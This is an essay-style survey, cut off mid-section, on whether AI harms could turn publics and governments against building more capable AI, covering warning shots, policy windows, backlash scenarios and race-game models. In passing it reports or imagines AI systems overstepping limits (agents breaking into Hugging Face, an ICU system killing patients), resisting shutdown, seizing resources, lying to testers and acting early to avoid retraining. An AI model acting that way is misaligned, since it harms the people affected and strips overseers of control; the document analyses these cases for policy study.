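# Could harm from today's AI turn the public and institutions against building more capable AI?

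## How an AI harm could lead to limits on AI development

AI systems on sale today can help people commit fraud, break into computer networks and plan attacks, and some have acted in ways that nobody authorised. People who work on AI governance (the laws and institutions that steer the technology) disagree about what would happen if one of these systems contributed to a serious disaster. The public, companies or governments might decide to slow or stop the development of more capable AI, or they might fix the particular weakness and carry on.

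Suppose a criminal group uses a commercial AI system to write malicious software that locks the computers of thirty hospitals for a week, and patients die. Police recover the group's conversations with the system and announce that its members had little technical skill and could not have carried out the attack without AI. The story stays in the news for weeks, and voters call their representatives. A legislator has spent two years trying to interest colleagues in a bill requiring a licence to train any AI model above a certain size, and she now has the votes to pass it. The bill becomes law, an agency with inspectors and the power to issue fines enforces it, and a developer postpones its next model because it cannot get a licence.

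If the police never found the conversations and the official inquiry blamed the hospitals for running old software, the same attack and deaths would lead the legislature to fund hospital security, and AI developers would carry on as before.

### Which systems and which harms

The AI in that story is a long way short of what some writers call transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways:

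- It could perform, without human help, all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, without human help and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages.
- It could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to drive the transition itself.

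Sub-threshold AI is any system less capable than that. The term is usually understood to include today's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models.

The line was never sharp, and it has become harder to draw now that AI laboratories report that their systems do part of the research. Karnofsky said that both definitions leave room for judgement and that neither strictly implies the other. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the short version misunderstand it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that existing systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also write that the automation of AI research by AI "has only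 just begun".

Karnofsky's test requires an AI system to do all of a laboratory's research unaided, so a system that does part of it under human direction fails. But AI's share of the research can grow gradually, with no particular day on which it becomes the whole, and nobody can check at the time which technology people will eventually credit with a transition. Someone who thinks AI-led research is already the start of a transition will say that frontier models have crossed the line or are crossing it. Someone else may expect even human-level AI to matter no more than the internet did, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues allow for. The political question can be answered without settling this disagreement, as long as more capable systems remain to be built and people could still decide against building them.

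A dangerous project is a deliberate activity that could cause serious harm and that AI makes easier, such as a cyberattack, weapons work, mass fraud or an autonomous weapons programme. How much easier is a matter of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they had before. (An autonomous weapons programme could in principle go far enough to count as transformative under Karnofsky's test, so the two categories are not sealed off from each other.)

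AI can cause harm even when nobody misuses it. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out many steps with little human direction, can act without permission. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lawful uses can also have bad effects. If thousands of firms replace their clerks with software, a town can lose its main source of work.

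These sources of harm probably differ as much in the political reactions they provoke as in how they happen. When a criminal misuses AI, the public can punish him and may feel that is enough. When an AI agent does something nobody asked for, people become suspicious of the developer, and therefore of its next model. Job loss has no obvious culprit and usually can't be tied to a particular date.

### Warning shots, warning signs and galvanizing events

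Writers on AI risk often call an incident that might change minds a warning shot. An early use is in *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The essay describes a world that has handed much of its work to AI systems, some of which seek influence for its own sake. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists shutdown. People broadly understand the danger but don't know how large it is, and reducing it is expensive, so society may fail to respond until it gets a "clear warning shot". Christiano adds that if engineers do well at catching small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones, so good everyday safety work would remove the events that could have persuaded people to do more.

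The essay also describes a scenario without a warning shot. Companies, police forces and legislatures use AI to hit targets that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and drift away from the purposes behind those targets. People get richer for a while. Populist movements push for reform but misdirect their efforts, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. This extreme case of harm from lawful use suggests why such harm may provide little warning even when it is large.

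Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, uses a stricter definition of a warning shot. He defines it as an event that makes a substantial share of the people who matter, including governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin). The event should change the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. This standard is high enough that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about worse pandemics.

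AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects the competing terms and notes that people use them inconsistently. One definition it quotes, unlike Kokotajlo's, requires a warning shot to be a global catastrophe. A warning sign is any event that increases concern about a kind of existential risk, whether or not it is a catastrophe, so an alarming laboratory result could qualify. A galvanizing event is one that makes people more willing to act. A warning sign may not be a galvanizing event, because people can become more afraid of AI without becoming more willing to do anything about it.

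In AI policy, "warning shot" is most useful as a term for a harmful or alarming event, short of global catastrophe, that makes people take a larger future risk seriously. An event can meet this definition without convincing most sceptics or leading anyone to act.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied focusing events, which are similar to warning shots, for forty years. John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on how governments choose which problems to address. He used it for crises and disasters that call attention to a problem, but also for powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and has since argued that Kingdon's was too broad.

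*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, and it harms an identifiable place or community or reveals possible future harm to one. The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get.

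The hospital attack would meet all of these conditions, but rising unemployment would not. Unemployment would come to government's attention through what Kingdon called indicators, the statistics that document a changing problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that indicators that build up very fast can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does. A sudden collapse in employment in one occupation might have that effect.

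Attention is only part of what Kingdon thought necessary. He described three streams that run more or less separately:

- the problem stream, the issues that compete for policymakers' notice;
- the policy stream, the proposals that specialists have already worked out;
- the politics stream, which takes in the party composition of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood.

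When somebody manages to join the three, a policy window opens for a short time and large changes become possible.

The release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in November 2022 illustrates how the streams work. Although the release hurt nobody, *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a focusing event, a highly visible occasion that made the technology's potential tangible and open to dispute. It is a marginal case by Birkland's standard because, although it was sudden and everyone learned of it together, the harms were hypothetical and not concentrated in any particular place or group. It fits better with Kingdon's looser idea of a powerful symbol.

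ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. Earlier rules had mostly dealt with deepfakes and the control of online information, and *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) credits ChatGPT's launch with turning policymakers' attention to general-purpose AI. The European Union already had a draft AI Act that negotiators could amend.

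Political responses to AI varied. The British government's white paper of March 2023 put growth first and proposed regulating "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", while people outside government increasingly thought that rules might have to cover the development of advanced systems. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers and found, in preliminary results, that academics led the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

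A policy window did open, but it was narrow. Several countries founded AI safety institutes, thousands of researchers signed open letters, and governments issued a non-binding declaration at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain, but none of this obliged any developer to slow down. The streams model does not explain well why policy can stay the same on an issue that everyone has noticed. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains this using an older idea from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, the policy monopoly, which is a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Policy changes when the monopoly breaks down. If the ministries in charge of AI define it as a source of growth, an incident has to change that definition before it can have much other effect.

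### Five responses and six links

"People turned against AI" can mean at least five things.

| Response | What changes | After the hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | Which side people take | More people tell pollsters that AI needs stricter rules |
| Greater salience | How much weight people give the issue against others | Some of them choose a candidate because of it |
| Rules on a particular use | What people may do with AI that already exists | Selling AI tools for extortion becomes a crime |
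| Limits on development | What developers may build, how fast and on what conditions | Developers need a licence to train very large models |
| A halt | Whether developers build more capable AI at all | Training of more capable models stops |

These changes can happen separately and in any order. A government can limit development while most voters are focused on other issues, and a company can pause its own training without a vote or a law. Public opinion can also shift a long way without changing what developers do, and a strict rule against AI extortion may not affect next year's model.

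Getting from an incident to an enforced limit on development takes roughly six steps, and each can fail.

1. Harm. Something bad has to happen, or come close enough to frighten people. If AI gives the attackers no real uplift, their attempt may simply fail.
2. Notice. The public and officials have to learn of it. A hospital that quietly pays the ransom and reports nothing ends the matter there.
3. Attribution. People have to judge that AI caused the event, whether or not they are right. An inquiry may blame old software instead. Equally, the public may blame AI for an attack that would have succeeded without it.
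4. Demand for action. Concern has to last. The political scientist Anthony Downs described in 1972 a cycle in which alarm rises suddenly and then fades as people see what the remedies would cost.
5. Available policy. Somebody needs a workable proposal that reaches development. Without one, legislators take what is to hand, and DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters merely send more money to existing institutions.
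6. Enforcement. An authority has to act. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, uses the name "enforcement gap" for cases where the harm is visible and no authority does anything. Its illustration includes AI-misuse incidents in 2025 that drew no sanctions.

Suppose each of the six links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. All six would then hold about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If each had a 50% chance, all six would hold one time in 64. The links are not independent, however, since a very deadly attack makes both notice and lasting demand more likely. DeLeo and colleagues report research finding that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, whereas accumulated experience of the same problem does, so a chain that breaks after one attack may hold after the fourth.

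Genewein and colleagues, who work for a company that builds frontier models, write that large, visible accidents or credible near misses could make further scaling politically, legally or commercially infeasible even if it remained technically possible. They also write that economic pressure and rivalry between states could override a slowdown, and they treat the balance between the pressures to slow down and to continue as an open research question.

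Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the chain from an AI harm to limits on AI development. Arguments and models can establish what would have to be true for the chain to hold, and past accidents with other technologies can show how governments responded. Controlled trials can measure how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. Records of real incidents can establish that harm occurred, that people noticed it, and sometimes what caused it. Surveys can measure what people say they want, and experiments that vary the messages people see can identify what changes their answers. The record of government action can show which demands became enforced rules.

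## Arguments about which harms would change minds

### Why some people expect a backlash

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) by 2043 at 20%. It offered $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it that the chance was below 3%. Trevor Klee entered an essay arguing that the fund had considered only the technical obstacles.

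Klee expects AI of intermediate ability to come first, and one such system to have a heavily publicised mishap. Frightened voters and regulators would then set AGI back by a few decades at least. His model is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody and still marked a turning point for the American nuclear industry. He sketches four civilian mishaps:

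- A school's automated security system refuses to lift a lockdown during a shooting, so pupils can't get out. Parents demand that people be able to override such systems, and the rule spreads to all AI.
- An AI-generated populist convinces viewers that paedophiles staff a Californian school, and a riot follows. Lawsuits reach the makers of the underlying language model.
- A drug cartel uses AI to invent and test new forms of methamphetamine, and the federal drug agency claims jurisdiction over all AI.
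- A politician uses automated propaganda, perhaps to win an election, and Congress makes anyone who supplies large datasets check who the customers are.

He also thinks a military accident, or a terrorist attack with an autonomous drone, could lead governments to treat AI like artillery, which civilians can't easily develop.

These stories depend mostly on their last step, from reacting to a mishap to restricting the development of more capable AI. A rule requiring an override for school doors governs a particular use, and Klee gives no reason why legislators would extend it to a company training a new model. Only big companies and academic laboratories could comply with his dataset rules, and big companies build the frontier models. He assumed that their internal caution would hold them back, which was easier to believe before ChatGPT. A government that comes to see AI as a weapon may also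 spend more on it. Klee says that none of the four mishaps would be fatal to AI development, and his forecast runs to 2043, so nothing has refuted it yet.

Moral disgust could have the same result without regulation. If people came to see working on AI as shameful because it took their jobs, made pornography of their neighbours or helped a terrorist, researchers might leave for other software work, investors might sell their shares, and banks and landlords might turn the companies away. If a law followed, colleagues and neighbours would help to enforce it by reporting violators. AI researchers may be unusually sensitive to this pressure because they are used to admiration and could find other well-paid jobs. But tobacco, gambling and arms are still large industries, even though many investors have avoided them for decades. Stigma is probably also weaker when the people who disapprove of a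 product use it every day.

lc (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, makes a narrower prediction in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. Cynics were saying at the time that COVID-19 had killed millions without making governments take pandemics seriously, so an AI disaster would change nothing either. lc answers that the public sees a pandemic as a natural event, with only dull institutional failures to be angry about, whereas a reactor accident comes with an industry to blame. If the press could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company's laboratory, lc would expect a near shutdown of AI research.

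lc's distinction helps to explain why the number of deaths predicts political consequences so badly. The replies to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* show where the prediction is weak. A country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil by refusing to build reactors, but if it bans AI research, the research can move abroad or into secrecy. Smaller accidents with weaker systems are also likelier than the enormous one that lc imagines, and they may not lead to strong rules. Rob Bensinger, one of the commenters, finds it entirely plausible that a disaster would delay AGI and entirely plausible that it would hasten it. He expects it to rescue a civilisation only if that civilisation was already close to managing the problem. lc agrees that governments would handle the aftermath badly, and doubts that an AI able to kill on that scale would stop short of killing everyone.

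### What an event would have to do

Some people who want a halt to AI development have listed eight conditions that a harmful event would have to meet to change minds, and concluded that quite possibly no event will meet them all.

To change minds, a harmful event has to be likely enough to happen, and it has to come while people can still do something about the larger danger. It has to be visceral, as empty petrol stations are and a stolen database usually isn't. It should be sudden, because people can adjust to a harm that grows gradually. It should also be unexpected, because a town that has prepared for a hurricane learns little about hurricanes when one comes, however suddenly it arrives. People revise their beliefs when something they had thought implausible happens and they can't put it down to bad luck.

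Next, people have to attribute the harm to AI. They then have to become hostile to further AI development. An AI-assisted attack can just as well make them want more AI for their own protection, though optimists tend to assume it will turn them against development. Finally, a response has to be ready and have influential supporters. It helps if governments have already tried easier remedies and seen them fail.

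The table applies seven of these conditions to four commonly discussed cases. It leaves out whether a response is ready, because that depends more on preparation than on the kind of event. The grades are rough judgements based on argument, and a reader could reasonably raise or lower several of them by one step.

| Condition | Pandemic made with AI's help | AI in military command | Armed robots facing people | Attack on infrastructure |
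|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Timely | Uncertain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Visceral | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Pass |
| Sudden | Pass | Fail | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | Pass | Fail | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Attributed to AI | Fail | Pass | Uncertain | Pass |
| Backlash | Fail | Fail | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Military command is a weak candidate for changing minds because armed forces have introduced AI gradually and mostly in secret, and the officers who use it to find targets like the results. If a rival's drones suddenly started winning every engagement because AI had written their software, generals elsewhere would be shocked, but they would probably order the same software.

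Film of an armed robot confronting a person would affect people much more, especially if the person were a fellow citizen at a protest. But they might blame the police force or the robot's manufacturer and never think of the laboratory whose model made it work. In a war, voters may prefer losing machines to losing soldiers.

People would readily feel the effects of an attack on a water or power system, and investigators can sometimes tell that an AI agent carried it out from how fast the intruder worked. But people already expect cyberattacks, and if a hostile state were responsible, they would be angry at that state before they were angry at AI.

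The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a small real test of the backlash condition. By the company's account, reported in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, an autonomous agent carried out tens of thousands of actions against its systems, and the company used a Chinese open-source model because the safety restrictions on American models got in the way of its defence. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* traces the alliance to frustration over those restrictions, but regards it as mostly a lobbying effort to protect open models from regulation. So one response to harm done by AI agents was an organised push for fewer limits on AI. But the victim was an AI company, and the families of dead hospital patients might want something quite different.

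### The pandemic case

Most people think first of a small group using AI to help design a virus that kills several million people when they imagine a warning shot. Judged by size alone, this harm ought to be the most persuasive.

To blame AI for a pandemic, investigators would have to show that somebody made the virus and that AI made a difference. Investigators still have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and such uncertainty is common after pandemics. A virus's genome might also contain no sign of whether its designer consulted an AI model or a textbook.

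The best evidence would be the group's conversations with the AI, but these may not be available. If the group downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, no company would have any records. If it used a company's service, the company may have kept the conversations only if an automatic filter flagged them as dangerous, and a filter able to do that might well have blocked the help. A careful group would spread its questions over several accounts and several companies' models, so that no single conversation looked like a weapons project. A company that did have records would also have to come forward with them, knowing that this could ruin it.

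Timing is also a problem. Officials dealing with a severe pandemic would have little attention left for AI policy, while model training in data centres could continue much as before.

If investigators overcome all this and the public accepts that AI helped cause the pandemic, the obvious demands would be for faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. AI could help with much of that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI, consider this case in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine the AI companies replying that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies could say a more intelligent model would have seen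 through the trick. Either reply might be partly true, which would make it hard to answer in a legislative hearing.

The two failing grades in the table may still be too harsh. lc's distinction weakens the pessimists' case here, because a pandemic that investigators traced to a commercial product would, unlike COVID-19, have an industry behind it. A plot that police foiled might even do more for AI policy than one that succeeded, because investigators would have living suspects, seized laptops and readable conversations, and officials would have time to think about them. But a foiled plot frightens people much less.

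### Weaker systems and worn-out alarms

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general reason to doubt that a disaster would lead to the right response. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people a chance to shut it down. A disaster that people survive and can learn from will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Anyone who wants to keep building more capable AI can then correctly point out that this system was nothing like superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

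The premise is open to doubt. Today's models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might be excellent at breaking into computers but misjudge the rest of what seizing power requires. Developers also keep retraining and replacing models, so one might act too early because it expected retraining to change its goals. In either case, people would see an AI try to seize power and fail.

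Political responses also don't have to fit their causes. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the September 11 attacks, after which the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. They say a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments were ready to use it. The precedent is uncomfortable because few people now see the Iraq war as an example of good policy.

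Repeated alarms may wear people out. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same supplement, is about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the most easily alarmed person always raises a concern about AI too early, when other people are right to dismiss it. The concern is then hard to raise again, even after the technology has caught up. They list events that people used to say would count as warnings, such as models lying to the researchers testing them, and conclude that the world did nothing about any of them.

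Near misses have a similar weakness. Some people look at the Cold War's false alarms and see several times when nuclear war almost began, while others point out that it never did.

Deaths might not change minds either if people hear conflicting accounts of the cause. Campaigners for a pause in AI development describe a scenario in which an AI system runs the machines in many intensive-care units, decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died, and kills several thousand of them. One hospital reports a power cut, another reports a faulty software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, most people already have an explanation and have lost interest. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now have different pictures of reality, each shaped by its own algorithmic feed,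 so they may not even hear the same warning.

This seems to conflict with the finding by DeLeo and colleagues that accumulated experience of a problem opens policy windows better than a single event does. Both may be right, because alarms in which nobody gets hurt may dull people's reactions while repeated injuries to identifiable victims strengthen them. If so, laboratory demonstrations make poor warnings, and a run of moderately harmful attacks could change more minds than one strange and frightening incident.

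### Preparing a response, or preparing for the harm

If an event's meaning is not obvious, people who explained it beforehand will have an advantage. In the intensive-care case, somebody would need the authority to demand the AI company's records in the first week, before the power-cut story became accepted. Legislators could also agree in advance on what evidence would justify suspending a training run, which would bind them before panic or lobbying could change their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected COVID-19 to lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research, whether or not a laboratory had caused the pandemic. No such ban followed, and they think the subject may now be harder to deal with because it has become partisan.

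A movement that has already drafted a ban when a disaster comes will look to many people as though it had been waiting for one. It will also be tempted to blame the accident on the danger it worries about most, even when the cause was something else.

Some people would object that this discussion treats a good response as a failure. When criminals use AI to shut down hospitals and the government pays to secure hospital networks, patients become safer, including from criminals who don't use AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think resilience is the right response to harm from AI. One argument for this is that somebody will eventually get around limits on a model by obtaining an equivalent one elsewhere, whereas repairs to a network help against any attacker.

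The disagreement is mostly about whether future harms will resemble present ones. Better hospital security helps somewhat against a cleverer criminal, but little against an AI system that can outthink everyone defending the hospital. People who expect such a system can't accept resilience as a substitute for limits on development, while people who don't expect one have no reason to want the limits. A disaster caused by a present-day system wouldn't change either group's views much.

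### Accidents as a route to a ban

Philosophers have asked whether people who want a ban should be trying so hard to prevent accidents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat a worldwide ban on research into more capable AI as one of four ways in which humanity might survive the technology. Decision-makers don't agree that the danger is serious, the benefits of AI tempt them, and each loses out by stopping alone. Accidents could help with the disagreement, because enough of them might convince people. They could also help rival governments to coordinate, because a vivid accident gives everyone the same obvious thing to ban, namely the capability that caused it. (Game theorists call an option that people converge on because it stands out a Schelling point.)

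Not any accident will do. AI must clearly have caused it, and it must not look like something that a small change to the system would have prevented. Size pulls in two directions, since big accidents are more persuasive and less likely. Some invented numbers show how this works:

- A small accident that is 90% likely to happen, with a 1% chance of leading to a ban if it does, adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a ban.
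- A serious disaster with a 20% chance of happening and a 15% chance of leading to a ban adds 3 points.
- A colossal one, with chances of 2% and 60%, adds 1.2 points.

On these guesses the middle case matters most. Other guesses would give another answer, and nobody has good ones.

Cappelen and colleagues add that a near-accident might be enough, or even a fake one staged by people who want a ban. In what they call the Crucial Scenario, an AI system in 2030 is capable of destroying a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes and developers carry on. In 2040 they release a more powerful system that gets past the old safety technology and destroys humanity.

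They conclude that safety research has a hidden downside when it prevents accidents that would have led to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, since one accident might barely change the chance of a ban and would do its harm regardless. They recommend "accident leveraging", or working to raise the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. Some of the implications are mild, such as holding the whole industry responsible and not just a few bad actors. But they also say it gives some reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards over requiring a licence before release, because licensing would prevent more accidents. Forgoing licensing would mean giving up a restriction that governments could impose now for the chance of a larger one later.

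They acknowledge that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor polluting devices in general. None of the restrictions that followed accidents has yet had to last anywhere near the thousand years or more that they have in mind.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, accept that a ban may be necessary but reject relying on an accident to win support for it. They argue that accidents are unpredictable, and that companies profiting from a system will describe a small one as a fixable glitch. A nearly fatal accident may come too late. There may be no serious warning if dangerous systems behave well until they are strong enough that they no longer need to. And people who did nothing to prevent one accident will struggle to persuade others that they care about the next.

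On moral grounds, they doubt that anyone may make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might turn out to be unnecessary. Without that objection, a count of expected lives could seem to justify letting an accident happen. Suppose an accident would kill 100,000 people, but letting it happen would raise the chance that eight billion people survive by one in 80,000. The expected lives lost and saved are equal, so any larger increase would seem to justify the deaths. But nobody can estimate so small a change in probability, or even be sure that it is an increase, since Bensinger thinks a disaster might just as well hasten the danger. A method that can justify mass death with a number too small to measure would justify almost anything. The people who died would also have had no say, and it would make little difference to them that somebody had allowed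 the accident rather than caused it.

Having a bill ready is still prudent, just as it is for emergency services to prepare for disasters they are trying to prevent. The objection applies when someone weakens a safeguard, or declines to build one, because the harm would be politically useful.

### Job loss as an alternative

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment instead. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will be out of work while they search or retrain, and some won't retrain because they expect AI to take the next job too. Mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch, and anger over lost work has produced movements before, such as the Luddites, who opposed the machines displacing them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions, joined by small businesses and other employers with something to lose, would demand a global ban on frontier AI research. Labour movements have far more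 members than AI safety organisations and may be better at coordinating across borders.

The plan depends on job losses coming fast. If they come slowly, new jobs appear, governments placate the discontented with small concessions, and workers blame themselves for letting their skills go out of date. So Sterri and Skjelbred say the strategy might mean supporting faster automation in the short run and opposing measures that cushion it, such as a universal basic income.

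They acknowledge serious risks. Skilled people with no work and a grievance might use AI to commit atrocities. Mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, who would be poor partners for an international agreement. Dangerous AI might also arrive before the labour backlash does, but they expect widespread automation to come first because investors won't pay for ever more capable models unless earlier ones make money. This is plausible as long as investors insist on seeing profits first, but they have often been willing to wait.

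Workers who have lost their jobs would also have more reason to demand limits on using AI in workplaces than on training new models. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on deployment alone would be dangerous, because research would continue during the ban and more capable systems would be released all at once when it ended. Yet such a ban seems to be what an angry labour movement would be most likely to win. Much of their argument depends on the movement targeting frontier research instead, as they hope it would.

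Sterri and Skjelbred grant that their plan is ethically dubious, but think it better than exploiting accidents, since people generally accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives them due notice. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a firm that automates to save money doesn't need its former clerks to suffer and loses nothing if the state supports them, whereas the plan relies on workers' suffering and support for them would undermine it. Sterri and Skjelbred also recognise that people who had helped to speed up automation could hardly lead a revolt against it. They therefore propose that some members of the AI safety community hasten the job losses while others build the coalition with the unions. They leave open whether this could stay secret. If it didn't, the workers would learn that some of their new allies had wanted them to lose their jobs.

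## Why a shared danger may not slow competitors

Even if an incident convinced two rival governments that more capable AI could kill millions of people, each might keep building it because it expected the other to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, describes and disputes the usual reasoning that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. This reasoning treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Researchers have recently used several models to examine whether a greater danger can break this pattern, and their results conflict.

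### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two governments racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, the other is the follower, and the game then ends. The leader pays an investment cost I. With probability p the AGI turns out not to pursue the goals its makers intended, and a global disaster costs each government D. Otherwise the AGI produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. The payoffs are:

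- Leader: (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I
- Follower: (1 − p)SV − pD

A government prefers to lead when the first line is larger than the second. The expected disaster cost, pD, is the same in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. As long as the follower gets less than half the prize, a government will want to move first whenever

V > I / [(1 − p)(1 − 2S)].

D does not appear in this condition, so a disaster ten times as harmful would not change it. D does affect whether deploying is worthwhile in itself, which requires V > (I + pD) / [(1 − p)(1 − S)]. When the prize lies between the two thresholds, a range Tan calls the suicide region, a government deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by letting the rival deploy.

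Both thresholds follow from the payoffs, but Tan's printed condition for the suicide region to exist does not. The correct condition is D > SI / [p(1 − 2S)], so in a winner-takes-all race (S = 0) any shared loss, however small, creates a suicide region. Tan also starts from a prize that fluctuates at random and a p that falls as safety research continues, but the volatility of the prize appears in none of the thresholds, and the result depends only on the two payoff lines.

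Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive. The two cases differ mainly in what each side expects the other to do. A government that doesn't launch a nuclear strike expects peace, a payoff of about zero. A government that holds back in the AGI race expects its rival to deploy, so its payoff is −pD.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prize is 100, the chance of disaster is 10%, the winner takes everything and building costs nothing. The table shows one government's expected payoff for two sizes of shared loss.

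| What happens | Shared loss of 500 | Shared loss of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It builds first | 40 | −110 |
| The rival builds | −50 | −200 |
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |

If the rival will build anyway, the government can only choose between the first two rows. Building first is better by 90 in both columns, and would be even if the shared loss, D, were a million, because D is the same in both rows. If the rival would stay out, the government is choosing between the first row and the third. Only building then brings the shared loss, so the government does better not to build if D is above 900.

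Governments are rarely certain what their rivals will do. If q is the chance that the rival builds even if this government doesn't, staying out is better once the loss D exceeds 900/(1 − q). That threshold is 1,800 if q is 50% and 9,000 if q is 90%. If q is 100%, no loss is large enough to make staying out better. An incident that makes everyone think a disaster would be worse can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how likely each side thinks the other is to hold back.

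Someone defending Tan could say that q will tend to be high. If the prize keeps growing, a rival that would stay out today may find building worthwhile in two years. Its competitor then has a reason to build slightly before that, which gives the rival a reason to build even earlier. This holds only if neither side expects anything to restrain the other in the meantime.

An incident could also lead to a penalty K that only the leader pays, which is the aim of a liability law. If the leader pays only after a disaster, K has to exceed 900 to make following more attractive than leading, but 90 is enough if the leader forfeits a deposit merely for deploying an uncertified system. Tan's text describes the second arrangement, but the equation is for the first. The December 2025 draft also gives a formula for the penalty needed to close the suicide region. In a winner-takes-all race, the formula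 gives zero, whereas the payoffs imply D. A revised version raises the penalty to 2D to make the leader take account of both countries' losses. That follows from the equation, but Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral. A smaller penalty would still help, though a government might be willing to pay it to dominate the world.

A higher estimate of p may not by itself remove the incentive to lead. If an incident convinced both governments that the chance of disaster was 50%, leading would still beat following by 50. But the penalty needed to deter a leader would fall from 900 to 100, as would the shared loss needed to deter a government whose rival stays out. Evidence that AI is hard to control is therefore most useful alongside a penalty or some reason to trust the rival.

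Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it is severe enough to bring in liability or a treaty for sharing the winnings. In the example, promising the follower 40% of the prize would cut the advantage of leading from 90 to 18. A warning shot could even speed up the race. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance. The advantage of leading is then 90 + 0.1D, where D is the harm from a disaster, so the worse the disaster, the stronger the reason to get there first. Tan calls the added 0.1D the saviour premium. An accident in a rival's laboratory seems especially likely to produce it.

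### When holding back lowers the risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, on the same scale.

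Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper considers. Racing against a state that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The paper's formulas then give these results:
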